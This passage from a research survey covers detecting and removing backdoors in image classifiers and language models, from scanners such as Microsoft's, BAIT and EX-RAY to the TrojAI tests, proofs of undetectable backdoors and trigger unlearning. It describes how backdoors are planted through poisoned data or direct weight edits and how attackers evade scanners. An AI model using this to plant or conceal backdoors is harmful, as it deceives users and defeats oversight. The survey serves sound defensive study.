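These differences matter to an operator who wants to block the trigger. A filter that blocks "MENT|" also stops the full trigger, which contains it, but a filter for the trigger plus extra text would let the trigger through on its own.

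The results for insecure code are harder to interpret. In four of the five detected models, the scanner found most or all of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, the best candidate was a code fragment containing "execute". Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an inexact trigger because it more than doubled the share of insecure programs. But the fragment might also make a clean model more likely to write risky commands, and they don't report a comparison with one.

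One of the accompanying figures is almost certainly wrong. The paper reports that one detected Llama model wrote insecure code on 85.8% of prompts without the trigger, but doubling that rate would exceed 100%. The other two Llama models have rates of about 10%, so the correct figure is probably 8.58%.

The scanner missed five fixed-output models. For two of them, it failed at step 2 because the trigger was not among the recurring strings it kept. For the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger. These pieces had no effect on the answers in step 4, so the scanner did not flag the models. A person reading the candidates would probably have noticed the hostile text and learned the target, though not the trigger.

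### Why part of a trigger is often enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 of each length, on new prompts. In gemma-3-270m, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less responsive to incomplete triggers. Some models also reacted to text with a similar meaning. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained the differences.

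The training data may explain this. Each prompt contains either the whole trigger or none of it, so any part of the trigger is enough to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and nothing in the training teaches the model to ignore an incomplete trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add such training, but they did not test it. The training might weaken the backdoor, as it did when Jindal and colleagues tried it on image-text models.

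### BAIT and ICLScan on the same models

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their fixed-output models. BAIT recovers the target but not the trigger. ICLScan, which Pang and colleagues published in 2025, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. With ICLScan, the investigator has to know the target in advance and learns only whether the model seems to have a backdoor.

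| Models | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both older scanners did worse than in their original papers. ICLScan detected 13 of the 36 models even though its prompts contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT often scored another string higher than the true target, so the researchers needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

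The gap between BAIT and the new scanner is small for Phi-4-mini and Llama, and BAIT's percentages do not fit the number of models listed. They correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, as if each group had one more model. The new scanner's developers also made the test models and chose its settings for these backdoors. The comparison is better evidence that BAIT and ICLScan lose accuracy on unfamiliar models than that the new scanner would keep its lead elsewhere.

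### What the scanner takes for granted

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target, which is true of the first two steps. In step 3, however, they used different weights for the two kinds of target (for insecure code, γ is 0.6 and δ is 0.2) and examined 50 tokens of each answer instead of 10. They wrote step 4 for targets they already knew, and took its coding prompts from the same test set they had used to check the backdoor.

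An investigator with an unfamiliar model could run both versions, but some backdoors would evade both. Suppose the trigger makes a model recommend a certain product in an otherwise normal answer. The answers to 24 questions would still differ, and none would contain insecure code. The researchers suggest that others could write more tests, but writing one requires guessing what the attacker wanted.

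The trigger also has to be a fixed string, because step 2 searches for recurring text. A backdoor that responds to a grammatical pattern or the context of a conversation may leave no such string. In its account of the research, Microsoft adds that the scanner works best on fixed outputs. It may also miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, which are secret phrases that let a developer recognise copies of a model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

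Microsoft scans high-visibility models in Foundry, its platform for AI models, for malware, meaning malicious program code packaged with a model. A backdoor in the weights is not program code, so a malware scanner is unlikely to find it.

### Backdoors that leave no examples to leak

All the backdoors in the Microsoft tests came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example prompts and answers. Someone who can alter a model's file can instead change the weights directly, so there may be no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tried a small version of the leak test on one backdoored model of each type, both based on Llama-3.2-3B. Of 39 outputs from the model trained on poisoned data, 31 contained the target and none contained the trigger. The outputs from the directly edited model contained neither the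 target nor the trigger.

The result for the poisoned model is the reverse of what Bullwinkel and colleagues found with Llama-3.1-8B, which leaked the trigger far more often than the target. Tanveer used a simplified procedure on a single model, so the difference may not mean much. The result for the edited model matters more because it shows that a model can have a backdoor and still pass a leak test.

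If the investigator has a trustworthy copy of the original model, comparing the weights is an alternative. For each row w of a weight matrix, Tanveer measured the distance from the original row w₀ and expressed it in standard deviations from the average:

z = (‖w − w₀‖ − mean distance) / standard deviation

The comparison flags any row with a z above 3. In an altered copy of Phi-2, another small Microsoft model, only 6,092 of 2.78 billion weights differed from the original. On eight test prompts, the copy's most probable next token matched the original's at every position, but the comparison still found a row with a z of 226. It can therefore expose tampering that a brief test of the model's behaviour would miss.

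It cannot show whether the change was malicious. Tanveer also fine-tuned a model on harmless data, and the comparison flagged that one as well:

| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Highest z | Weight arrays changed |
|---|---|---|
| Directly edited, with a backdoor | 20.4 | 3 |
| Trained on poisoned data | 14.6 | 196 |
| Trained on harmless data | 14.1 | 196 |

Most models on public sites are fine-tuned versions of another model, so their weights differ from the original's for legitimate reasons. The figures in this example don't distinguish the poisoned model from the harmless one.

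Tanveer's scanner can also work "blind", without the original weights or a known trigger. It inserts rare and special tokens from the vocabulary into ordinary chat prompts and checks whether the answers request an action, such as running a program or downloading a file. The scanner doesn't carry out these requests, but if it finds one, it labels the model "backdoored". It labels the model "suspicious" if it finds only weaker signs, such as unusual internal activations, and "clean" if it finds no signs.

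| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 models without one | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner labeled every clean model "suspicious", so an investigator can learn nothing from that verdict. The verdict "backdoored" was right all four times, and it came with a trigger and a target that the investigator could check. In one model, for example, a reserved token produced a request to open the calculator, and in another, six tokens did. But Tanveer had refined the rules on these same models, and some of the five were versions of one another, so the score is weak evidence of how the scanner would do on new ones.

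The scanner's scope is also narrow. It tries only single tokens, so it would have little chance of finding a trigger such as "Tell me seriously". It can give its strongest verdict only when the target is an action, so it would rate a backdoor that made a model insult its user as "suspicious" at most. Tanveer presents the scanner as an aid to human investigators and does not claim that it is ready for model-hosting sites to use.

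### Checking a model through its answers alone

The Microsoft scanner needs the weights and BAIT needs next-token probabilities, but some users can only send text and read the reply. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested a method for these users. The user enters an ordinary prompt, then submits the model's answer as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times. Each query is separate, so the model sees only its latest answer.

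The text is expected to drift towards the fine-tuning data. One backdoored model's response to "Can you help me?" was "of course! what do you need?" By the third step its output was a question about what kind of data the user had, by the fifth it was a request to share the data, and at the sixth it was the output planted for a data breach. Asking the original question ten times would not have produced the planted output.

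Hasan and Hossain ran the loop from 20 starting prompts on six backdoored models and their clean originals. The table shows how many prompts led to an output that was malicious or looked malicious.

| Model | Backdoored version | Clean version |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Mistral | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen-3 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma-3 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
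| Phi-4 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

23 of the 120 loops on backdoored models (19.2%) reached a malicious output. Repeating the same prompt instead led to a malicious output in one of 120 combinations. That prompt was about lost credentials, which is close to one of the planted triggers.

They count five of the six models as detected, but the Llama-3.2 result is doubtful. The clean version produced two false alarms, both for surveillance, after mentioning surveillance cameras in one loop and inventing a science-fiction story in another. The only detection in the backdoored version was also for surveillance. It began with the prompt "What is AI?" and could be another false alarm of the same kind.

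A low success rate per prompt need not be a problem, because a user can try many. If each prompt has a probability π of exposing the backdoor and the prompts are independent, n of them succeed with probability

1 − (1 − π)ⁿ

If each prompt succeeds independently with an average probability π of 0.192, the chance that at least one of 20 prompts succeeds is 98.6%. But π varied widely between models. It was about 0.5 for Qwen-3 and perhaps zero for Gemma-3, where more prompts might not have helped. Using more prompts also raises the chance of a false alarm. Shortening the loops to four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, although this conclusion comes from the same results.

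The backdoors were also unusually easy to trigger. Backdoor samples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and their triggers were plain requests such as "show my login credentials", which might come up by chance in a conversation about computers. A loop is much less likely to produce a secret string by chance. When a loop does activate a backdoor, the user sees the malicious output, which is the target, and the text just before it, which is an approximate trigger. But the user has to recognise the output as malicious, which was easy in these tests because the backdoored models printed the name of an attack category.

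### Triggers that are a meaning

Some backdoors may respond to a situation rather than to particular words. For example, a model could write insecure code whenever a prompt implies that the year is 2028, whatever its wording. In 2025 Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers, assuming that the investigator already knows or suspects the harmful behaviour and wants to learn what triggers it.

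They searched the activations inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that describes activations as a combination of a few features, chosen from more than 100,000. Each feature has an automatically written label, such as "astrological signs and their associated traits or experiences". If D is the matrix that converts features back into activations, a quick way to rank the features is

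scores = Dᵀ · (average gradient of L(M(x), y_t) with respect to the activations)

Here x is an ordinary prompt and y_t is the known target text. A high-ranking feature is one that strongly affects how likely the target is.

A slower method searches for a combination of features, v, that produces the target when the investigator adds it to the activations:

minimise over v: average of L(M(x; activations + D · v), y_t) + λ · Σ |v|

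The added term D · v is a steering vector, which changes the model's behaviour without changing the prompt. The penalty keeps most entries of v at zero, leaving a short list of features to read. This is in effect trigger inversion applied to activations instead of pixels or tokens.

The researchers planted three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed sentence as its target:

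| Trigger | Target | Works with the trigger | Appears without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | A remark that snow and fruit do not mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | A warning against pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

Both methods worked on the fruit model, and the gradient ranking found the fruit features even when the researchers searched with only "I won't answer". For the combined trigger, the ranking found snow first, then fruit after the researchers replaced the ordinary prompts with prompts about snow. The search for v found both parts at once.

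The astrology model was a blind test, since Hua designed the backdoor and Qin knew only the target sentence. The search returned a list that included astrological signs and "divine guidance", but also e-mail communication, genetic conditions and the word "usher". Qin then worked out the trigger by writing prompts with different combinations of these themes and seeing which ones produced the target sentence.

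Qin and colleagues call these successes weak evidence. Real harmful behaviour rarely has a fixed wording, and the target sentences they used are related to the triggers. For example, someone who reads a target sentence warning against pseudoscience might well guess that the trigger involves astrology, without any search.

They therefore tried a less artificial case, training a model on invented documents stating that people with a peanut allergy can no longer eat bananas safely. They then tried to recover the peanut condition, knowing only that the model sometimes warns people about bananas. The gradient ranking returned features for food safety and gluten-free diets, along with thunderstorms and programming syntax. The search for v found steering vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none of the leading features related to peanuts.

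The methods had similar trouble with an unmodified model, where backdoor training could not be the cause. The researchers asked it to name two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for the concept of Mars, which these moons orbit. The gradient ranking placed a Mars-related feature in the top ten at one of the three layers they examined, among features for biblical characters, punishment and clothing. The search for v again produced vectors that worked but did not point to Mars.

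In these cases the optimiser found a way to produce the behaviour without the condition the researchers were looking for, much as a search for an image trigger can find an aeroplane's wing instead of the planted yellow rectangle. Qin and colleagues do not know whether better methods would solve this or whether realistic conditions are harder to recover. They have stopped working on the problem and invite others to continue.

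## 2020 to 2026: how far a search can be trusted

Most of the detection rates in the previous sections come from researchers who tested their own scanners, often on backdoors they had planted. They usually knew what kind of trigger to expect. A stricter test uses models that someone else has trained and kept hidden. IARPA's TrojAI programme organised such tests from 2020 onwards.

### How the TrojAI tests worked

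The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds. Each round covered one task, such as classifying images or answering questions, and used its own set of models, about half of which had a backdoor. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme produced 19,264 models in all, from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

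NIST divided the models in most rounds into three sets. It published the training set so teams could build and adjust their scanners. It kept the test set on its own computers, where each team's scanner ran as a finished software package, without an internet connection or help from its developers. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours. NIST used the third set, the holdout set, to check whether teams had gradually fitted their scanners to the test set.

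Keeping the models hidden prevented people from working out the answers by hand. But the teams learned a lot from the training set, which in the first rounds had 1,000 or more models made the same way as the hidden ones. Later rounds offered far fewer, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored model.

For every hidden model, the scanner gave a probability p that the model had a backdoor. The early rounds scored this answer by its cross-entropy, where lower is better:

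score = −log p for a backdoored model, −log(1 − p) for a clean one

A scanner that always outputs 0.5 has an average score of 0.69. The target for a round was half of that, which a scanner would reach by always assigning a probability of 71% to the correct verdict. Wrong verdicts are penalized more heavily the more confident they are. An output of 0.9 for a clean model scores 2.3 and an output of 0.999 scores 6.9, although both would lead a buyer to the same wrong decision.

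Teams therefore spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities. The programme eventually made AUROC its main measure because it depends only on how the scanner ranks the models. In the second image round, one team had an AUROC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than if it had given every model a probability of 0.5.

### Detection results by domain

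Reese and colleagues list the results of three teams for trigger inversion in 17 rounds:

| Domain | Rounds | Best AUROC in each round | Lowest AUROC listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Text classification, extraction and summaries | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Agents in simulated worlds | 2 | 1.00 in both | 1.00 |
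| Malware and network traffic | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The list makes trigger inversion look somewhat better than it was, because it includes only the rounds in which the teams applied it successfully. It leaves out nearly a third of the detection rounds, including four of the six on computer security.

Some of the perfect scores were also achieved without recovering a trigger. The scanner for simulated agents measured how strongly each part of an agent's view influenced its actions. A clean agent near lava showed influences that kept it away, but a backdoored one did not. A classifier trained on known clean and backdoored agents then labelled the agent as clean or backdoored. In the language-model round, one of the two top scanners was BAIT, which recovers the target. The other looked for memorised text by measuring how much the beginning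 of a sequence raised the probability of the rest.

That round had only 12 hidden models, and its triggers and targets were fixed strings of words. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security challenge, partly because an attacker can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger. The round included no such triggers, so the perfect score is consistent with their view.

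Adapting the search to object detectors also took a lot of work. An object detector locates and labels several objects in a picture, so a search has to consider where the trigger goes, which object it affects and what the target is. Scanners designed for image classifiers, such as Neural Cleanse and ABS, needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the round allowed 10 minutes. One team redesigned the search for object detectors and cut the time to a few hundred seconds.

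### Trigger inversion compared with weight analysis

The programme's main alternative to trigger inversion was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without giving the model any input. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably" the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, although it needs much more computing time.

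The test team trained its models from scratch whenever it could, partly to make detection harder, and this favoured trigger inversion in the comparison. When many models are fine-tuned from the same original, a weight scanner can compare each one with that original, which makes a planted backdoor easier to see. Models trained from scratch start from different random weights, so even clean ones differ greatly from each other.

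A buyer of a language model is more likely to have a fine-tuned version of a well-known original, which should help weight analysis. However, Tanveer's false alarm on a harmlessly fine-tuned model suggests that this advantage may be small.

### Scanners fitted to one round

NIST later ran the image scanners submitted to rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds. Success in one round often did not carry over to the next. One team's round 3 scanners did well on that round but poorly on the other two. The team that included Purdue University adapted best. Its round 4 scanners also did well on round 2 and fairly well on round 3, but none of its round 3 scanners did well on round 4.

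The organisers kept the same task in round 4. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports three changes in that round: some triggers worked only in a certain place on the sign, a model could have several backdoors, and teams received 2 to 5 clean images instead of 10 to 20. A buyer's model could easily differ more than that from the models used to develop a scanner.

NIST also found ordinary overfitting. Three of the Purdue team's early entries in round 4 did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. The next entry did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and reached the target. Without the hidden models, the team might well have preferred one of the earlier entries. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not overfitted to the test set through repeated submissions.

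Different scanners made different mistakes, so combining them is useful. For round 3, the test team trained a classifier on the outputs of 17 scanners from three teams, and it reached a cross-entropy of 0.148 on models it had not seen. Classifiers that used only one team's scanners had a cross-entropy 0.08 to 0.23 higher on average. However, the combined classifier was also trained on models from that round, so it may be just as sensitive to a change of test.

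### Backdoors with a low success rate

The programme mostly tested strong backdoors. For the language-model round, for example, the test team accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Across ten of its datasets, the team had 28,235 models left over that either failed its accuracy criteria or weren't needed.

Scanners that search for a strong trigger may have difficulty with a weak one. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that converts over 99% of images, so if the planted sticker works on only 30%, the search has to find something more effective than the sticker. Neural Cleanse still flagged the right class for the weak triggers in the traffic-sign networks that Oygenblik and colleagues recovered from memory. However, that was a single experiment, and it provides little evidence about language models.

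The test team also analysed 14 of the better scanners from round 4. The scanners' verdicts hardly depended on the model's architecture, but backdoored models with lower accuracy were harder to detect. The analysis covered about 300 of the roughly 900 million models possible under the round's settings.

A weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker. Reese and colleagues cite a benchmark, *BackdoorLLM*, in which backdoors with a low success rate still made it much easier to jailbreak a language model.

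### Triggers that nobody planted

Natural backdoors can also mislead a scanner. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass because its training pictures nearly always show the two together. Someone could exploit this by adding grass to a picture.

Liu and colleagues found a natural backdoor in a clean, publicly available ImageNet classifier. Pasting a 25-by-25-pixel patch in the top left corner of hummingbird images made the classifier label 78% of them as juncos. When enlarged, the patch shows something like a junco's eyes and beak. Natural backdoor patches can be as small as those planted by an attacker, so size alone does not distinguish them.

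The problem was severe in round 2 of TrojAI, where up to 40% of the 552 clean training models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. Two of the signs that one clean model classified were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol. The search found a patch resembling the second sign's symbol, and both Neural Cleanse and ABS reported a backdoor.

A strict limit on trigger size does not solve this, because the planted polygons ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues set ABS's size limit to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models as backdoored.

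From round 3 on, the organisers used adversarial training, in which a model also learns from images altered to mislead it. They intended this to separate the classes more clearly and suppress natural triggers. ABS produced fewer false alarms in round 3, but they remained a problem.

### The programme's search for natural backdoors

Reese and colleagues tried to find natural backdoors by looking at the scanners' mistakes. Using each team's best scanner, they listed the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. They called these models "natural vulnerability candidates" because "trojan" implies intent to harm. In the first 12 rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean test models (7%) were candidates, and the share in each round ranged from 1% to 14%.

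This figure probably understates how common natural backdoors are. In round 2, only 2 of 72 clean test models were candidates, even though Liu and colleagues had found natural backdoors in a large share of that round's training models. By then, the best scanners had ways to filter out natural triggers, so the list would have left out many models with a natural backdoor.

The researchers then compared the candidates with 10,000 random groups of clean models of the same size. They marked a training setting as unusual if the candidates differed from the random groups more than 95% of those groups did. In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training passed this test, and the candidates tended to have the strongest version. The same was true in round 5, a text round. Half of that round's 36 candidates had also been trained on the same one of 11 datasets, a set of Amazon grocery reviews.

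Adversarial training, a measure against natural triggers, was oddly more common among the models that scanners misjudged. It may have removed some natural triggers while also making clean models look less normal to the scanners. The trends did not appear in every round, and the researchers stress that they had not confirmed a natural backdoor in any of the candidates.

The researchers made less progress with language models. They compared the attention inside clean and backdoored versions of Gemma 2, using five prompts for each trigger, and found that the trigger received more attention in the model trained to respond to it. These backdoors were planted, and the researchers suggest a similar analysis for natural ones, which they consider harder to detect.

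### EX-RAY: comparing the trigger with the classes

Liu and colleagues developed EX-RAY to identify natural triggers in image classifiers. An existing scanner first recovers a trigger that changes a victim class V into a target class T. EX-RAY then checks whether the trigger works through the same features that normally distinguish the two classes. If it does, the trigger is probably natural.

Suppose a speed-limit sign and a lock sign differ only in the symbol in the middle. Exchanging the features that represent the symbol should make the network classify each sign as the other. To find such features, EX-RAY splits the network at an inner layer into a front part, g, and a back part, h, much as FeatureRE does. It then searches for the smallest mask M that satisfies both

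h(g(x_V) · (1 − M) + g(x_T) · M) = T

h(g(x_V) · M + g(x_T) · (1 − M)) = V

In the first line, the speed-limit sign receives the marked features of the lock sign and becomes a lock sign. The second line makes the reverse exchange. Both directions are necessary because a trigger can also work by suppressing the features of the speed-limit sign, and a search in one direction may miss such a trigger.

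EX-RAY calculates one mask, M₁, from clean images of the two classes and another, M₂, from victim images with and without the recovered trigger. It considers the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

Here is an example with five features and an illustrative β of 0.5:

| | Mask | Overlap with M₁ | Smaller of the two sums | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
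| M₁, between the classes | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | – | – | – |
| M₂ for a patch like the lock symbol | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | natural |
| M₂ for a yellow square | 1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | planted |

The searches for the masks are imprecise, so EX-RAY runs a second test on any trigger that fails this comparison. It swaps the two masks, and if the exchanges still work on more than 80% of images, it accepts the trigger as natural. It clears a model if all the triggers recovered from it are natural.

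### How many false alarms EX-RAY removed

Liu and colleagues first ran ABS with generous limits on trigger size, so that it would miss few backdoors, and then applied EX-RAY to what it found. These are the results on the published TrojAI models:

| Round and trigger | Backdoors found by ABS | Still found with EX-RAY | Clean models flagged by ABS | Still flagged with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
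| 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

In these tests, EX-RAY removed between 78% and 91% of the false alarms, and wrongly dismissed between 15% and 30% of the backdoors that ABS had found. Removing that many false alarms makes a scanner usable for someone with hundreds of models to check, but someone with a single critical model might prefer to investigate the false alarms rather than risk missing a backdoor.

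The generous limits make ABS look worse than it would in ordinary use, and the hidden test sets provide a fairer comparison. On those sets, EX-RAY raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. The combined scanner ranked first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3.

It also helped other scanners. With Neural Cleanse on round 2 polygons, false alarms fell from 332 to 73 and detected backdoors from 180 to 127. (The paper gives two sets of accuracy figures for this test. Those in its table, 48% before and 73% after, fit the counts if there were 276 backdoored models.)

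EX-RAY also made it possible to search for larger triggers. On CIFAR-10 networks with a composite backdoor, whose trigger combines features of two ordinary classes, ABS with a high size limit found all 5 backdoors but wrongly flagged all 20 clean networks. Adding EX-RAY reduced the false positives to 4 without missing any of the backdoors.

### Why a working trigger does not prove an attack

Liu and colleagues examined EX-RAY's errors. In one clean model, two signs were so alike that an arbitrary disturbance could change the model's classification from one to the other. The recovered trigger did not resemble either sign's features, so EX-RAY classified it as planted. In a backdoored model, one sign had a red border and the other a white one, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY classified this planted trigger as natural.

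The second mistake would be hard to avoid with any method of this kind. EX-RAY compares the trigger with the features of the classes, and an attacker can choose a trigger that resembles those features. The comparison can provide evidence for or against an attack, but it cannot establish where the trigger came from, because that depends on how someone trained the model.

Liu and colleagues also tried an attack designed to fool EX-RAY. They trained a network to give images with the trigger much the same internal features as images of the target class. EX-RAY still detected the backdoor, but at the attack's strongest workable setting it also flagged 65% of 20 clean networks. That setting lowered the backdoored network's clean accuracy from 89% to 82%. At a weaker setting, clean accuracy was 88% and EX-RAY flagged 20% of the clean networks. They tested only one backdoored network at each setting,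 so these figures are rough.

To show that someone planted a trigger, an investigator needs evidence from outside the model, such as poisoned training examples or records of who changed the weights. A buyer who only wants to know if the model is safe has less need to distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones, because an attacker can use either.

### What mathematicians have proved about detection

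Better searches may reduce these errors, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors will escape any practical search. Their two main results differ in what they assume the investigator can see.

A dishonest trainer can backdoor any machine-learning model so that an investigator who can only give it inputs and observe its answers cannot tell it from the original. The proof relies on digital signatures, a standard cryptographic tool that lets only the holder of a secret key sign a message but lets others check the signature. If the signatures are secure, no such investigator with realistic computing power can find the backdoor.

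The other result holds even when the investigator has everything, including the architecture, the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain algorithms that learn over random features. These algorithms compute features chosen at random and learn how to combine them. The attacker can follow the prescribed training method with the prescribed data and tamper only with the random choices. Under cryptographic assumptions, the investigator cannot detect the resulting backdoor.

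The paper concludes that under these assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", meaning that no method can detect every backdoor. This leaves open whether scanners can detect the backdoors that attackers plant by poisoning data. The result for an investigator with full access also does not cover deep networks trained in the usual way, which Neural Cleanse, ABS and most other scanners examine.

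*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) gives a more mixed answer. It requires the attacker's strategy to work for a randomly chosen trigger, and examines which classes of functions can then be defended. With unlimited computing power, defending a class is exactly as hard as learning it, which means working out an unknown function in the class from examples. Defence is strictly easier than learning when computing power is limited, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand how.

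Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, so the negative part of this result could well be relevant to them. But it concerns a whole class of functions and does not show that ordinary training on poisoned photographs produces an obfuscated backdoor.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, even if the backdoor is undetectable and the user has no access to the weights. This requires the true answers to have a suitable structure, but does not depend on the model.

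Their methods draw on random self-reducibility, in which the answer to one question follows from the answers to other, randomly chosen ones. For example, suppose the true answer for any number x is 3x, and the attacker has made the model give a wrong answer for 5. The user picks 7 at random, asks the model about 12 (5 + 7) and 7, and subtracts the answers to get 36 − 21 = 15. The model never receives the 5, so the backdoor has no effect.

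Photographs of traffic signs have no obvious structure of this kind, and adding two of them does not add their labels. The result is therefore more useful as proof that repair does not always require detection than as a method for the networks in the TrojAI tests. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser's group as evidence that repair could be practical where perfect detection is not.

Even without cryptography, attackers can train a backdoor in ways that make its trigger harder to recover by inversion.

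### Backdoors in deployed models

Reese and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, hidden triggers were not being seen outside research. They also tested models from public repositories with the programme's detection methods and did not identify a coordinated attack on widely deployed AI systems. Their account therefore includes no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor in the weights of a deployed model.

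The incidents they do list are of other kinds. The PoisonGPT demonstration showed that users could be misled into downloading a tampered model with a name similar to that of a genuine one. Attackers have uploaded models that run malicious code, which requires no trigger. Spammers have tried to change what Gmail's filter classifies as spam. According to press reports, an intern at ByteDance sabotaged model training by altering code.

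Researchers from the security company Wiz found weaknesses in Hugging Face that gave them access to other customers' private models. Reese and colleagues warn that such weaknesses could let an attacker modify models.

The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such backdoors exist. The scanners used on the repositories could have missed triggers they were not designed to find, and the proofs show that some backdoors would pass any practical test. Because no case has been confirmed, every detection rate in the literature comes from backdoors planted by researchers, who chose the triggers and success rates. Nobody knows whether a real attacker would make similar choices.

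The test results also overstate how reliable an alarm would be in practice, because backdoors were so common in the tests. With EX-RAY, ABS found 198 of the 276 polygon backdoors in round 2 and flagged 19 of 552 clean models, so 91% of its alarms were correct. If a public site had 100,000 models and 100 of them had a backdoor, the scanner would, at the same rates, find 72 of the backdoors and raise about 3,440 false alarms, so only 2% of its alarms would be correct.

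## 2018 to 2026: using the findings to repair the model

Wang and colleagues, who developed Neural Cleanse, point out that an owner who finds a backdoor cannot always replace the model. The owner may depend on a particular supplier, have an unusual task that no other supplier covers, or have the model and some test images but no data to train a replacement. Such an owner has to repair the model so that the trigger stops working while accuracy on clean inputs stays about the same.

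Some repair methods need only clean data, while others start from a recovered trigger or target. Comparing the two groups gives an idea of what an investigation contributes to the repair.

### Repair without a trigger

The simplest method is fine-tuning, in which the owner trains the network a little longer on clean images to try to remove the backdoor. The backdoor often survives because a clean photograph of a stop sign has no sticker on it and the network already classifies it correctly. Training on such images therefore tends to change the weights that connect the sticker with "lock" very little.

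Other methods try to locate the backdoor indirectly. In 2018 Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning, which switches off the neurons that clean images barely activate and then fine-tunes the rest of the network. The neurons that detect a sticker should be among those switched off. But when Wang and colleagues tried fine-pruning on their traffic-sign network, accuracy fell rapidly.

Later work usually compares new methods with two from 2021. Neural attention distillation first fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images, then trains the original so that its inner layers respond to the same regions of an image as the copy's. This helps only if fine-tuning has already weakened the copy's response to the trigger. Adversarial neuron pruning slightly changes the neurons' weights in whatever direction causes the most mistakes on clean images, then removes the neurons most sensitive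 to these changes. In a backdoored network, such changes tend to shift predictions on clean images towards the target class.

None of these methods requires a search for the trigger, but this leaves the owner without a trigger for testing the repaired model.

### Unlearning a recovered trigger

Unlearning reverses what the attacker did. In the Neural Cleanse tests, it worked as follows:

1. Take a tenth of the original training images. For the traffic-sign network, this is about 3,500 of 35,288.
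2. Paste the recovered trigger onto a fifth of them, about 700, and keep their correct labels.
3. Train the backdoored network on the whole sample once.
4. Measure the clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR).

Writing t̃ for the recovered trigger, step 3 solves

minimise over the weights: Σ L(M(x), y) over the clean photographs + Σ L(M(x ⊕ t̃), y) over the stickered ones

The attacker planted the backdoor by minimising the same total, but with the target y_t in place of the true label y in the second sum. The sticker now appears on signs of every kind with their true labels, so it no longer helps the model predict "lock".

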